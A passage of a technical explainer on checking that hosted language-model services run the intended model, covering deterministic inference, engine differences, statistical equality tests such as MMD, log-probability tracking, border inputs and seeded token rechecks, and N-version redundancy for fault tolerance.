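Other methods save time by targeting harmful errors and letting others pass. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of a network and found that faults in the calculations that decide which tokens attend to which did lasting harm when the model was processing text. Their system recomputes those calculations and uses lighter checks elsewhere, which added 1.65–6.76% to the running time of two small models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd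 and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that looks for weight updates that seem harmful and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. This worked in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Both teams tested their methods on simulated faults, which may behave differently from real defects.

### Why sound replicas still differ

These checks work because engineers first made the training software repeatable. Servers that answer users' requests usually run software that isn't repeatable, so two replicas can differ even when neither is defective.

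Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,253.4, which the computer rounds to 1,250. The result of a longer sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. An example from Thinking Machines uses 0.1 and $10^{20}$:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

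In the first sum, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that rounding removes the 0.1. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines found that the order of additions depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests a server processes together, because the software splits long sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers attribute the changes in order to the GPU's thousands of parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable sequence, but when He's team repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The server would give the same outputs again if it received exactly the same requests at the same times, but no single user controls what the others send.

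Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. Matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation (which rescales the numbers between layers) need this change because they involve long sums. Thinking Machines used these batch-invariant kernels to produce the identical Feynman completions it reported.

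Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones. A GPU processes small batches quickly by splitting each long sum among many processing units, but the split depends on the batch size, so batch-invariant kernels don't use this method. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured matrix multiplication at up to 527 trillion operations per second with the standard kernel and 194 trillion with the batch-invariant one, a loss of 63%.

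Whole systems lose less speed, because they also do other work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for serving models. The mode builds on the Thinking Machines kernels, and Gond and colleagues found that it processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second in a batch job of thousands of requests. The loss can be larger with few requests. With 11 running at once, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode, and a single request that needs a repeatable answer forces the other ten into the slower mode. These measurements come from early kernels and one 8-billion-parameter model, so better kernels may narrow the gap.

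### Decode, verify, roll back

LLM-42 is designed to produce repeatable output while using the fast kernels for most of the work. It relies on two observations. First, rounding seldom changes a token. When Gond and colleagues served the same requests alone and then in changing batches, the outputs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens before differing. Second, most standard kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so a batch of fixed size gives a repeatable result.

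The system first processes the prompt in a repeatable way to get the first token of the answer. It then drafts the next few tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is running, and holds them back from the user. Suppose it drafts three tokens. A verification pass runs the same model over the first token and the three drafts together, always in a batch of the same shape, and computes its own choice for each of the next four positions. If its first three choices match the drafts, the system releases the drafts along with the pass's fourth choice.

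If only the first draft token matches, the system releases that token and the verifier's own choice for the second position. It then discards the other drafts and resumes decoding from there. Each pass yields at least one new token. The system also replaces the model's working memory of the verified tokens with the values from the verification pass. Otherwise, rounding differences from the fast decoding could stay in memory and change a later token.

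Checking a few tokens at a time leaves most of the GPU idle, but checking a long window means recomputing more tokens when an early one fails. In tests with live requests, Gond and colleagues recomputed 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% with 256-token windows. They chose to check short windows from several requests together, which keeps the GPU busy without long rollbacks.

When one of 11 requests required repeatable output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of the normal mode. When every request in a batch job required it, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. It recomputed 11% of the tokens on the worst workload and under 2.5% on the rest. In the prototype, verification briefly halts all requests, including those that don't need it, and the system cannot yet reuse stored work when two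 prompts begin with the same text. Gond and colleagues checked that the method works on other models but measured its speed on only one.

Two replicas that both run LLM-42 on the same kind of hardware should write the same text for the same prompt however busy each one is, so an operator can compare them token by token. This is a weaker test than comparing bits, because a defective processor can alter the logits without changing which token ranks first. The texts will then match until the error affects a step where the top tokens are nearly tied. An operator looking for hardware faults would do better to compare the logits from the verification pass, or a hash of them.

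### The same weights in different software

Batching is only one source of differences. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) removed it by sending one request at a time. They ran five open models on the same GPU with the same 16-bit weights and greedy decoding, and changed only the engine, the program that runs the model. They compared five popular engines with a reference engine, Hugging Face's transformers library.

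A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.47% on school maths problems with the reference engine and 61.87% with the Ollama engine, a gap of 16.6 points. The answers differed on 27.37% of the 1,319 problems.

Most of this gap came from hidden settings. Ollama added a token to the start of the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. It also penalised repeated text by default, and this penalty harms step-by-step calculation. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so their effects probably overlap.

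Once Pape and colleagues had aligned the settings, smaller differences remained. Most engines save and reuse their work on the beginning of a prompt, which changes the order of later additions. Turning this off in Ollama raised the same model's score on a science test by 3.54 points, or 7 of 198 questions. Unpredictable GPU timing did matter in another engine, LMDeploy, where the order in which parallel calculations finished decided exact ties between tokens. Making LMDeploy break ties as the reference does lowered the score by 3.54 points. None of these numerical effects consistently helped or hurt.

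Exact matching would flag nearly every pair of engines. It would not distinguish Ollama's repetition penalty, which an operator would certainly want to know about, from a harmless change in the order of addition. Pape and colleagues consider it impractical to eliminate the numerical differences from fast engines. They recommend that researchers name the engine they used and that developers offer a slower, deterministic mode for testing.

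Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, makes a stronger case for exactness. Developers commonly use one engine to write the answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both hold the same weights, but they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The difference is easy to measure, since the training engine has to process the sampled text anyway. If $v_t$ is the token that the sampling engine wrote at position $t$, the average over $T$ tokens is

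$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_{\text{sample}}(v_t)}{p_{\text{train}}(v_t)}$$

Over enough text, this approaches the KL divergence between the engines, with the sampling engine as the reference. If the engines match exactly, every term is zero.

The simplest update rule assumes that training is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote the answers with the probabilities the training engine computes. If the probabilities used to write a 1,000-token answer differ from the training engine's by about 1% at each token, in random directions, the probability of the whole answer will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. If the errors all point the same way, the factor is about 21,000. The updates then reward or discourage answers in the wrong proportions.

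One fix is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by $p_{\text{train}}(v_t)/p_{\text{sample}}(v_t)$. A token to which the sampling engine gave a probability of 0.50 and the training engine 0.45 gets a weight of 0.9. The other fix is to make the engines agree bit for bit. In experiments by Thinking Machines, training without correction became unstable. Importance weighting stabilised it, and so did exact agreement, which brought the KL divergence between the engines to exactly zero. This is good evidence that the mismatch can destabilise training and that exact agreement prevents this, but since weighting also worked, exact agreement may not be necessary.

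Batch-invariant kernels are not always enough to achieve exact matching. Two engines running the same model often spread it over different numbers of GPUs, which also changes the order in which partial sums are added. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues addressed this with kernels that, according to Gond and colleagues' summary, produce bitwise identical results however many GPUs share the calculation.

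### Different chips and shared mistakes

A fully deterministic program may still give different results on different types of GPU, even if each type's result is repeatable. Thinking Machines notes that a new version of the software can also change the result. A company that serves a model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, can therefore require exact equality only within each group of identical machines. To check that the groups agree with one another, it still needs a comparison that tolerates some noise. It also has to recompute any stored reference results after a software update.

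A more basic limit is that exact replicas share their design errors, so comparing them cannot reveal those errors. Poolside's hashes exposed the 64-bit settings because only one replica had them. If the same bug had affected every replica, all the hashes would have matched. Fault-tolerant computers have the same weakness, since two processors running the same faulty program in lockstep make the same mistake at the same step. This is called a common-mode failure, and adding a third identical processor does not help.

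Exact matching would probably have missed the compiler bug at Anthropic that sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two TPU servers running the same compiled program on the same batch would likely both have dropped it. Engineers exposed the bug by comparing TPUs with CPUs, although the two cannot be expected to match bit for bit.

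## The case for testing differences against known noise

Nobody can expect copies on different chips or in different software to match exactly, and a customer may want to compare two vendors that share nothing except the model's weights. For such cases, Karvonen and colleagues ask whether two outputs differ more than honest runs (runs of the right model with the right settings) differ from each other.

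### Setting a threshold

Deciding whether a difference exceeds known noise is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that benign noise explains the whole difference. The tester chooses a score that grows as outputs move apart, then calibrates it by scoring many honest runs. If 10 of 1,000 honest runs score above 0.3, an alarm threshold of 0.3 gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the share of honest runs wrongly flagged. A miss is a real difference that stays below the threshold, and the test's power is the share of real differences it catches.

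Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Collecting more data reduces both, because averaging shrinks the noise without shrinking a lasting difference. Suppose the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 1 and a fault raises the average score by 0.1. With 100 scores, the standard deviation of the average is also 0.1, so the fault is hard to see. With 2,500 scores, it falls to 0.02, a fifth of the fault's effect.

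A false-alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable for a single test but not for continuous monitoring. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues set out to check 189 endpoints every hour, or 4,536 tests a day, which would produce about 45 false alarms daily at that rate. They therefore reported a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. Because this rule is so strict, random noise is unlikely to explain many of the 37 changes they found. They probably also missed an unknown number of smaller changes.

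### Comparing the texts of answers

Some tests need nothing from the provider except ordinary answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a provider and from a reference copy of the model, using the same sampling settings. To compare two answers, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If $\bar{s}$ is the average count over many pairs of answers, $P$ is the reference and $Q$ is the provider, their score is

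$$\text{MMD} = \bar{s}(P,P) + \bar{s}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{s}(P,Q)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) score is near zero when the same model wrote both the reference and provider answers, because a reference answer then resembles a provider answer as closely as it resembles another reference answer. For example, if answers are one token long, the reference might write "yes" or "no" with equal probability, while the provider writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.50, two provider answers with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.50. The score is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.50 + 0.82 − 1.00 = 0.32.

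A permutation test checks whether a score is larger than chance would produce, without requiring a theory of how the noise behaves. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the score, repeating this many times. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a score at least as high as the real one, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

Counting matches position by position can miss some differences. For example, one model might write only "A A" or "B B", and another only "A B" or "B A", each with equal probability. The two models never produce the same text, but each position is "A" half the time in both, so the score is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because methods that can in principle detect any difference need far more samples. A test that looks for identical whole answers, for example, may find no matches in a small sample.

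In simulations, models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for 50 tokens each. With 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized or watermarked copies (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected a fine-tuned model more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

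Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models. The audit accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and by the test's score its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

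These results may no longer apply, since providers have had two years to change their systems. They also don't identify the causes of the differences. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference's, which could result from a different sampling setting as easily as from different weights. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that an endpoint serves the unmodified model. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, had disclosed that it quantized models, but its endpoints passed every test. Either those endpoints ran at full precision or the test could not detect the quantization.

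Later experiments suggest that the second explanation is plausible. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the same kind of test on quantized copies of smaller models. The test detected the copies less than 20% of the time, and usually close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by a quantized copy from text generated by the original. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work with the same set-up had reached about 98% accuracy when the texts came from different model families.

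### Reading the probabilities of one token

Log probabilities show much more of the difference between two similar models than sampled text does. The 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues, with its one-letter prompt, uses those of the likeliest first tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. After several repetitions in each of two periods, the tester averages each token's log probability and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

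where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens seen. Suppose three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 in the first period, and −0.43, −1.54 and −2.50 in the second. The score is (0.03 + 0.06 + 0)/3 = 0.03. A permutation test then shows whether the ordinary fluctuation between requests could account for it.

Chauvin and colleagues compared one-token tracking with other methods on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. One-token tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeated runs of an algebra exam and 0.670 for the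 test by Gao and colleagues.

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tracking with this method would cost $0.14 a year, while the text comparison would cost $146 and the exam $332. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example.

A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually change weights throughout the network, which alters the response to almost any input. Prompts of up to 33 tokens improved the AUC by only about 0.01. Low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less, was harder for every method to detect.

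Testing only the first token can miss changes that don't affect how answers begin, such as a provider making a model stop writing earlier. Some detected changes may also be trivial. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. The larger difficulty is that most providers do not return log probabilities.

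### Prompts on which the top tokens tie

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues got similar sensitivity from the text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses what they call border inputs, prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are tied or nearly tied.

To see why such prompts are useful, let $g$ be the difference between the two leading logits and ignore all other tokens. At temperature $T$, the model picks the leading token with probability $p = \sigma(g/T)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If someone alters the model and shifts $g$ by a small amount $\delta$, then $p$ changes by about $\delta p(1-p)/T$. The randomness of one sampled token has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Dividing the squared change by the variance gives the strength of the evidence from one sample:

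$$\text{SNR}^2 \approx \frac{\left(\delta\,p(1-p)/T\right)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

For an exact tie, $p$ is one half and the result is $\delta^2/4T^2$, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-g/T}$, faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the evidence approaches zero. The general proof by Chauvin and colleagues covers a full vocabulary and any number of tied tokens.

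At temperature 1, a logit shift of 0.01 moves two tied tokens from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%, and a tester would need several hundred thousand samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, the same shift moves them to 73% and 27%, which a few dozen samples would reveal. If one token's logit had instead been ahead by 1, the model would pick that token practically every time at temperature 0.01, both before and after the shift.

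Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, and benign noise can tip a near-tie either way. Chauvin and colleagues therefore looked for suitable prompts by sending many very short ones, three times each at temperature 0, and keeping any that produced more than one first token. They tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one such prompt on 78% of them. A thousand prompts were enough for most of these.

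Chauvin and colleagues then drew 50 reference samples for each of five prompts and three new samples per prompt at each check. Three samples are so few that, with two equally likely tokens, all three will be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. To allow for this, they averaged the total variation over the prompts and counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. The total variation is 0.5 when one of two equally likely tokens starts to appear every time.

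This rule gave the count of 8 changes on 53 endpoints described earlier. It would have missed any change in the first or last few days of the 23-day trial, and any fault that operators fixed within three days.

In laboratory tests on nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. But B3IT's search for prompts depends partly on noise. If a provider adopted batch-invariant software, a tied prompt would probably return the same token every time at temperature 0, and the tester would have to search at a slightly higher temperature.

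An alarm from border inputs does not show how serious a change is, because all five prompts could collapse to a single token while nearly every user's answer stayed the same.

### Rerunning a text with the same random seed

A tester who has the model's weights can check the provider's text token by token, even when the provider samples at random. The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR relies on the way common software makes its random choices. The software draws a random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and picks

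$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$. This produces each token with exactly its softmax probability. The seed determines all the random numbers, so once the provider and the tester share a seed, the only thing left that can make them pick different tokens is a difference in the logits.

The tester feeds the provider's whole text through the reference model in one pass, as in teacher forcing, and works out which token the reference would have picked at each position. If $t^*$ is the token that the provider wrote, the score at that position is

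$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Suppose the reference's logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.3. The sums are 2.1, 2.0 and 0.3, so the reference picks the first token. If the provider wrote the first token, the score is 0. If it wrote the second, the score is 0.1, which a little rounding could explain. If it wrote the third, the score is 1.8, which rounding is very unlikely to produce. Counting mismatches would treat the second and third tokens alike.

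The tester limits extreme scores so that a few odd tokens don't dominate the average, then averages over a batch of text. Most tokens score zero even when something is wrong, so evidence builds up slowly. Karvonen and colleagues report that 300 tokens, about the length of one ordinary answer, were enough to detect 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9993. A tester who can tolerate few false alarms needs more text. The AUC over only those thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1% was 0.977 at 300 tokens and rounded to a perfect score at 1,000.

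Storing the model's working memory at 8 bits is a smaller deviation. It scored only 0.59 on the same strict measure at 300 tokens, and detecting it reliably took 10,000 tokens.

Averages also detect some faults better than others. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that, at 1% of positions, picked one of the model's top two tokens at random, ignoring their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not separate this fault from benign noise. When they counted only scores above the 99.99th percentile, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend monitoring several summary statistics together, because one tuned to widespread small errors can miss rare large ones.

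A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs even less text. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations, and the tester compares it with the reference model's activations, compressed the same way. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. But the provider has to modify its software to send these records, and the tester cannot use them to check whether the provider sampled the tokens correctly.

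### How much noise to allow

All these tests depend on which runs the tester accepts as honest. That choice made little difference in most of the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, but it mattered for one model. The table shows how often the provider's token exactly matched the one the reference would have produced, with the reference running on Nvidia's H200 GPU with the vLLM engine.

| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
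|---|---|---|
| Same GPU and engine | 99% | 99.9% |
| Older GPU (A100) | 99% | 97% |
| Different engine (Hugging Face) | 99% | 95% |
| Working memory at 8 bits | 97% | 96% |
| Weights at 4 bits | 92% | 93% |

For the Llama model, every honest set-up matches more often than every altered one, and a threshold between 97% and 99% separates them. For the Qwen model, no match-rate threshold can accept the different engine and reject the compressed memory. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, so a small rounding difference might change which parts process a token. Karvonen and colleagues are not sure whether this effect or the software explains the extra noise.

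The finer score has the same problem. When both parties used H200 GPUs, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that a provider was sampling the Qwen model at temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0. Once runs on A100 GPUs also counted as honest, the average score failed to detect the change even with 10,000 tokens. The 4-bit weights remained easy to detect.

Each set-up that a tester accepts as honest therefore means that faults causing differences of about the same size can go undetected. An operator can reduce this problem by calibrating a separate threshold for each type of machine, since it knows which type served each request. Outsiders usually don't know this, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for them. The tester deliberately alters the reference, for example by storing its memory at 8 bits, and flags any provider that differs from the unaltered reference by more than the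 altered version does. The tester still has to choose how large an alteration to tolerate, but this rule makes the choice explicit.

Supporters of exact matching can fairly object that some harmful faults are smaller than any such tolerance. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, the server that ruined a model made only about two errors per billion numbers in one test. A noise threshold would probably not have caught it.

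### Faults that affect few requests

So far the fault has affected every request. When it affects only a share $f$ of them, the tester first has to reach a faulty server. If requests are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ test queries does so is $1-(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

which is close to $3/f$ when $f$ is small. Anthropic's routing error of 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% at its worst. At 0.8%, a tester needs 373 queries for a 95% chance of at least one bad reply. At 16%, 18 are enough. On Google's cloud platform, where the share stayed below 0.0004%, the tester would need about 750,000 or more.

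These are minimum figures, because they assume that the tester recognises every bad reply and never mistakes a good one for bad. If only one bad reply in ten looks wrong, the 373 queries become about 3,700. If every bad reply looks wrong but so do 1% of the good ones, the tester has to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 1.8%. This takes roughly 2,300 queries for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 95%.

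The queries also have to be independent, and in that incident they were not, because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A tester who sent 373 messages in one conversation might have learned about only one server. In such a case, the effective sample size is closer to the number of separate conversations.

Monitoring systems that rely on averages also have difficulty detecting rare faults. An hourly check gives 24 replies a day. If one comes from a faulty server, it moves the day's average by only a 24th of the difference between the servers, which may be well within the noise. A daily check with 15 queries, as in the B3IT trial, would have had only an 11% chance of reaching a bad server when the error affected 0.8% of requests. An operator can avoid this problem by testing each server directly, because the fault then affects every query sent to the bad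 server.

### Testing the model or the whole service

A test can only detect changes in the part of the service that its queries pass through. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 did not alter the model, so even the most sensitive test of the model would have missed them.

To detect those changes, a tester would have had to send tasks through Claude Code itself. For the bug that kept clearing old reasoning, the tester would also have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. Such tests need many runs because whole programming sessions vary far more than single tokens. Anthropic later linked its instruction to keep replies short to a 3% drop on one evaluation. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, detecting it with the error rates used above would take about 4,000 independent tasks for each version. Running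 the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number.

The same distinction applies to Grok, xAI's model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A log-probability test can detect altered instructions if the endpoint under test also uses them, but a separate developer interface might not have used them.

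A test can also flag a provider that serves the right weights. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, where no shared seed is needed. They compared each provider's score with those of their own copies at different precisions. Groq scored close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow scored like an 8-bit copy, consistent with the precision each advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more from the reference.

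Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older version of the fixed text that surrounds each user's message, which probably explains much of their difference. Karvonen and colleagues say the high scores indicate a different specification, not necessarily a worse model.

The text wrapped around a prompt may matter as much to a customer as the model's numerical precision. Moonshot AI's comparison of companies that serve its Kimi K2 model is useful here because it measures how each vendor's version calls external tools. An error in the software that formats those calls would affect the result even if every weight were correct. The measure is coarse, though, and a vendor that does badly on it would still need a token-level test, with the same prompt text on both sides, to find out whether the model itself is at fault. Testers can separate errors in the surrounding software from errors in the model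 by first comparing the whole service as customers use it, then comparing the models alone.

### When the provider may be dishonest

Most of these tests assume that the provider makes honest mistakes. A provider that deliberately serves a cheaper model has a reason to pass them, so a test that detects accidental faults may be unreliable against it. Cai and colleagues conclude that audits based only on text offer limited protection, especially when the substitute closely resembles the original. In their experiments, models asked about themselves could give their family name and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision produced a reliable answer.

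Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities stronger evidence where providers offer them. Rerunning ordinary traffic with a shared seed probably gives stronger evidence still, because the seed determines almost every token and leaves the provider little freedom. This method requires open weights, or a tester the developer trusts with them, and a provider that accepts seeds and discloses how it samples.

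According to Karvonen and colleagues, activation records protect the network's calculations because a provider could produce valid records only by running the correct model, which would cancel the saving from using a cheaper one.

Other guarantees do not depend on noise. Some processors have a protected mode, known as a trusted execution environment, that can certify which program and model they are running. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising method of proof, but customers cannot force a provider to use it.

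Cryptographic proofs would not require trust in the hardware, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 30 minutes to commit to and prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

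## The case for channels that are built differently

Exact matching and noise tests cannot reveal a mistake that the reference also makes, such as reading a worn stop sign as a speed limit sign. Designers who worry about these shared errors want channels that reach their answers in different ways. When two such channels disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong.

In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate human computers repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, credits him with the first published version of this idea.

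### N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the 1970s. Several teams write programs from the same specification without communicating with one another, and the system runs all N versions and compares their results.

The specification describes what the program must do and includes as little as possible about how to do it, because a suggested method would draw the teams towards the same design. It may also require the teams to use different programming languages, algorithms or tools. The teams are not allowed to talk to each other, and a coordinating team answers their questions in writing. Avizienis calls the routes by which one mistake can reach two teams "fault leaks". A casual conversation, a flawed manual or a shared compiler can be a fault leak, and so can the specification, since an error or ambiguity in it may mislead every team.

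The specification also sets cross-check points, when every version outputs certain results. A decision algorithm then looks for a consensus. It can allow numbers to differ within a set range and ignore cosmetic differences in text, such as extra spaces. If two versions calculate altitudes of 10,000.2 and 10,000.4 feet and the permitted difference is 1 foot, they agree. If a system has only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority, so the system has to shut down safely or start some other recovery process.

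The method was attractive because channels with independent errors are rarely wrong together. If two channels are each wrong on 5% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. The comparator misses an error only when both channels are wrong and their answers match. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Avizienis with showing that if versions fail rarely and independently, the chance that a majority fails falls exponentially as the number of versions grows. At the same 5% error rate, that chance is about 0.7% for three channels and 0.12% for five.

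Under the same assumptions, exactly one of the two channels is wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of inputs. The drawback is that the system raises an alarm on each of these inputs, almost twice as often as a single channel would be wrong. The benefit also depends on the channels failing independently, which Eckhardt and Lee later showed designers cannot assume.

### Making learned models differ

For a machine-learning model, training examples largely take the place of a written specification, so wrong labels or missing cases can cause errors in every model trained on them. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) adapts N-version programming to such models and distinguishes differences between the models from differences between their inputs.

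The models can differ in architecture or in the whole learning algorithm. For example, Afrin and Machida (2024) combined a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with models of other types to classify images. Engineers can also train each model on different data, though this leaves less data for each. It is easier to train the same network several times from different random starting weights, but the copies still share their architecture and data. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, also suggest using different vendors and hardware.

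A designer with only one model can vary its input. Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, proposed running one program on several related inputs, such as the same data expressed in different ways, and comparing the results. For an image model, the inputs could be the original picture and copies shifted by a few pixels or slightly rotated. Learned models are often sensitive to such changes, which can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Using separate sensors makes the inputs differ more, since glare that blinds a camera may not affect a radar.

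Machida measures the two sources separately. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the error rates of two models, with $f_1$ the smaller. The overlap $\alpha$ is the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes. The persistence $\beta$ is the chance that a model which is wrong on one input is also wrong on a second input showing the same thing. The probability that both channels are wrong is then

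$$\text{two models, one input: } \alpha f_1 \qquad\qquad \text{one model, two inputs: } \beta f_1$$

$$\text{two models, two inputs: } f_1\left[\beta\alpha + (1-\beta)\,\frac{f_2-\alpha f_1}{1-f_1}\right]$$

The last formula adds two cases. In one, the first model would also have been wrong on the second input, and the second model makes the same error. In the other, the first model would have been right on that input, but the second model makes an error of its own.

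Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4. Both channels are then wrong 2.5% of the time with two models and one input, 2.0% with one model and two inputs, and about 1.1% with two models and two inputs. All three are better than a single channel but far worse than the 0.25% that independence would give. Adding a second input can also make joint failures more likely. If $\alpha$ were zero, two models given the same input would never both be wrong, but given separate inputs, each could fail on its own, and both would be wrong about 0.16% of the time.

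These formulas count the system as failing only when both channels are wrong. That is reasonable for a machine that can stop safely whenever the channels disagree. Otherwise, the system needs a way to determine which channel is right.

### Two channels reading digits

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tried the simplest version of this design, two classifiers and a comparator. The networks classified 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Doran and Reif first gave a network the same image 10,000 times and got the same output every time. Two identical channels would therefore have disagreed only because of random hardware errors, so they tested only pairs of non-identical networks.

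Some of the networks were fully connected, with every unit in one layer linked to every unit in the next. Others were convolutional, which means that they scan an image for local patterns. Each type came in versions that used one or two bits for the numbers inside the network. The comparator accepted an answer if both channels gave it and otherwise returned "undecided". The most accurate network, a convolutional one with two-bit weights, made 39 errors when it worked alone. These are the results for three of the ten pairs:

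| Channels | Both right | Same wrong digit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 9,815 | 112 | 73 |
| Fully connected and best convolutional | 9,824 | 22 | 154 |
| One-bit and best convolutional | 9,946 | 24 | 30 |

Over all ten pairs, the undecided share ranged from 0.30% to 1.58%.

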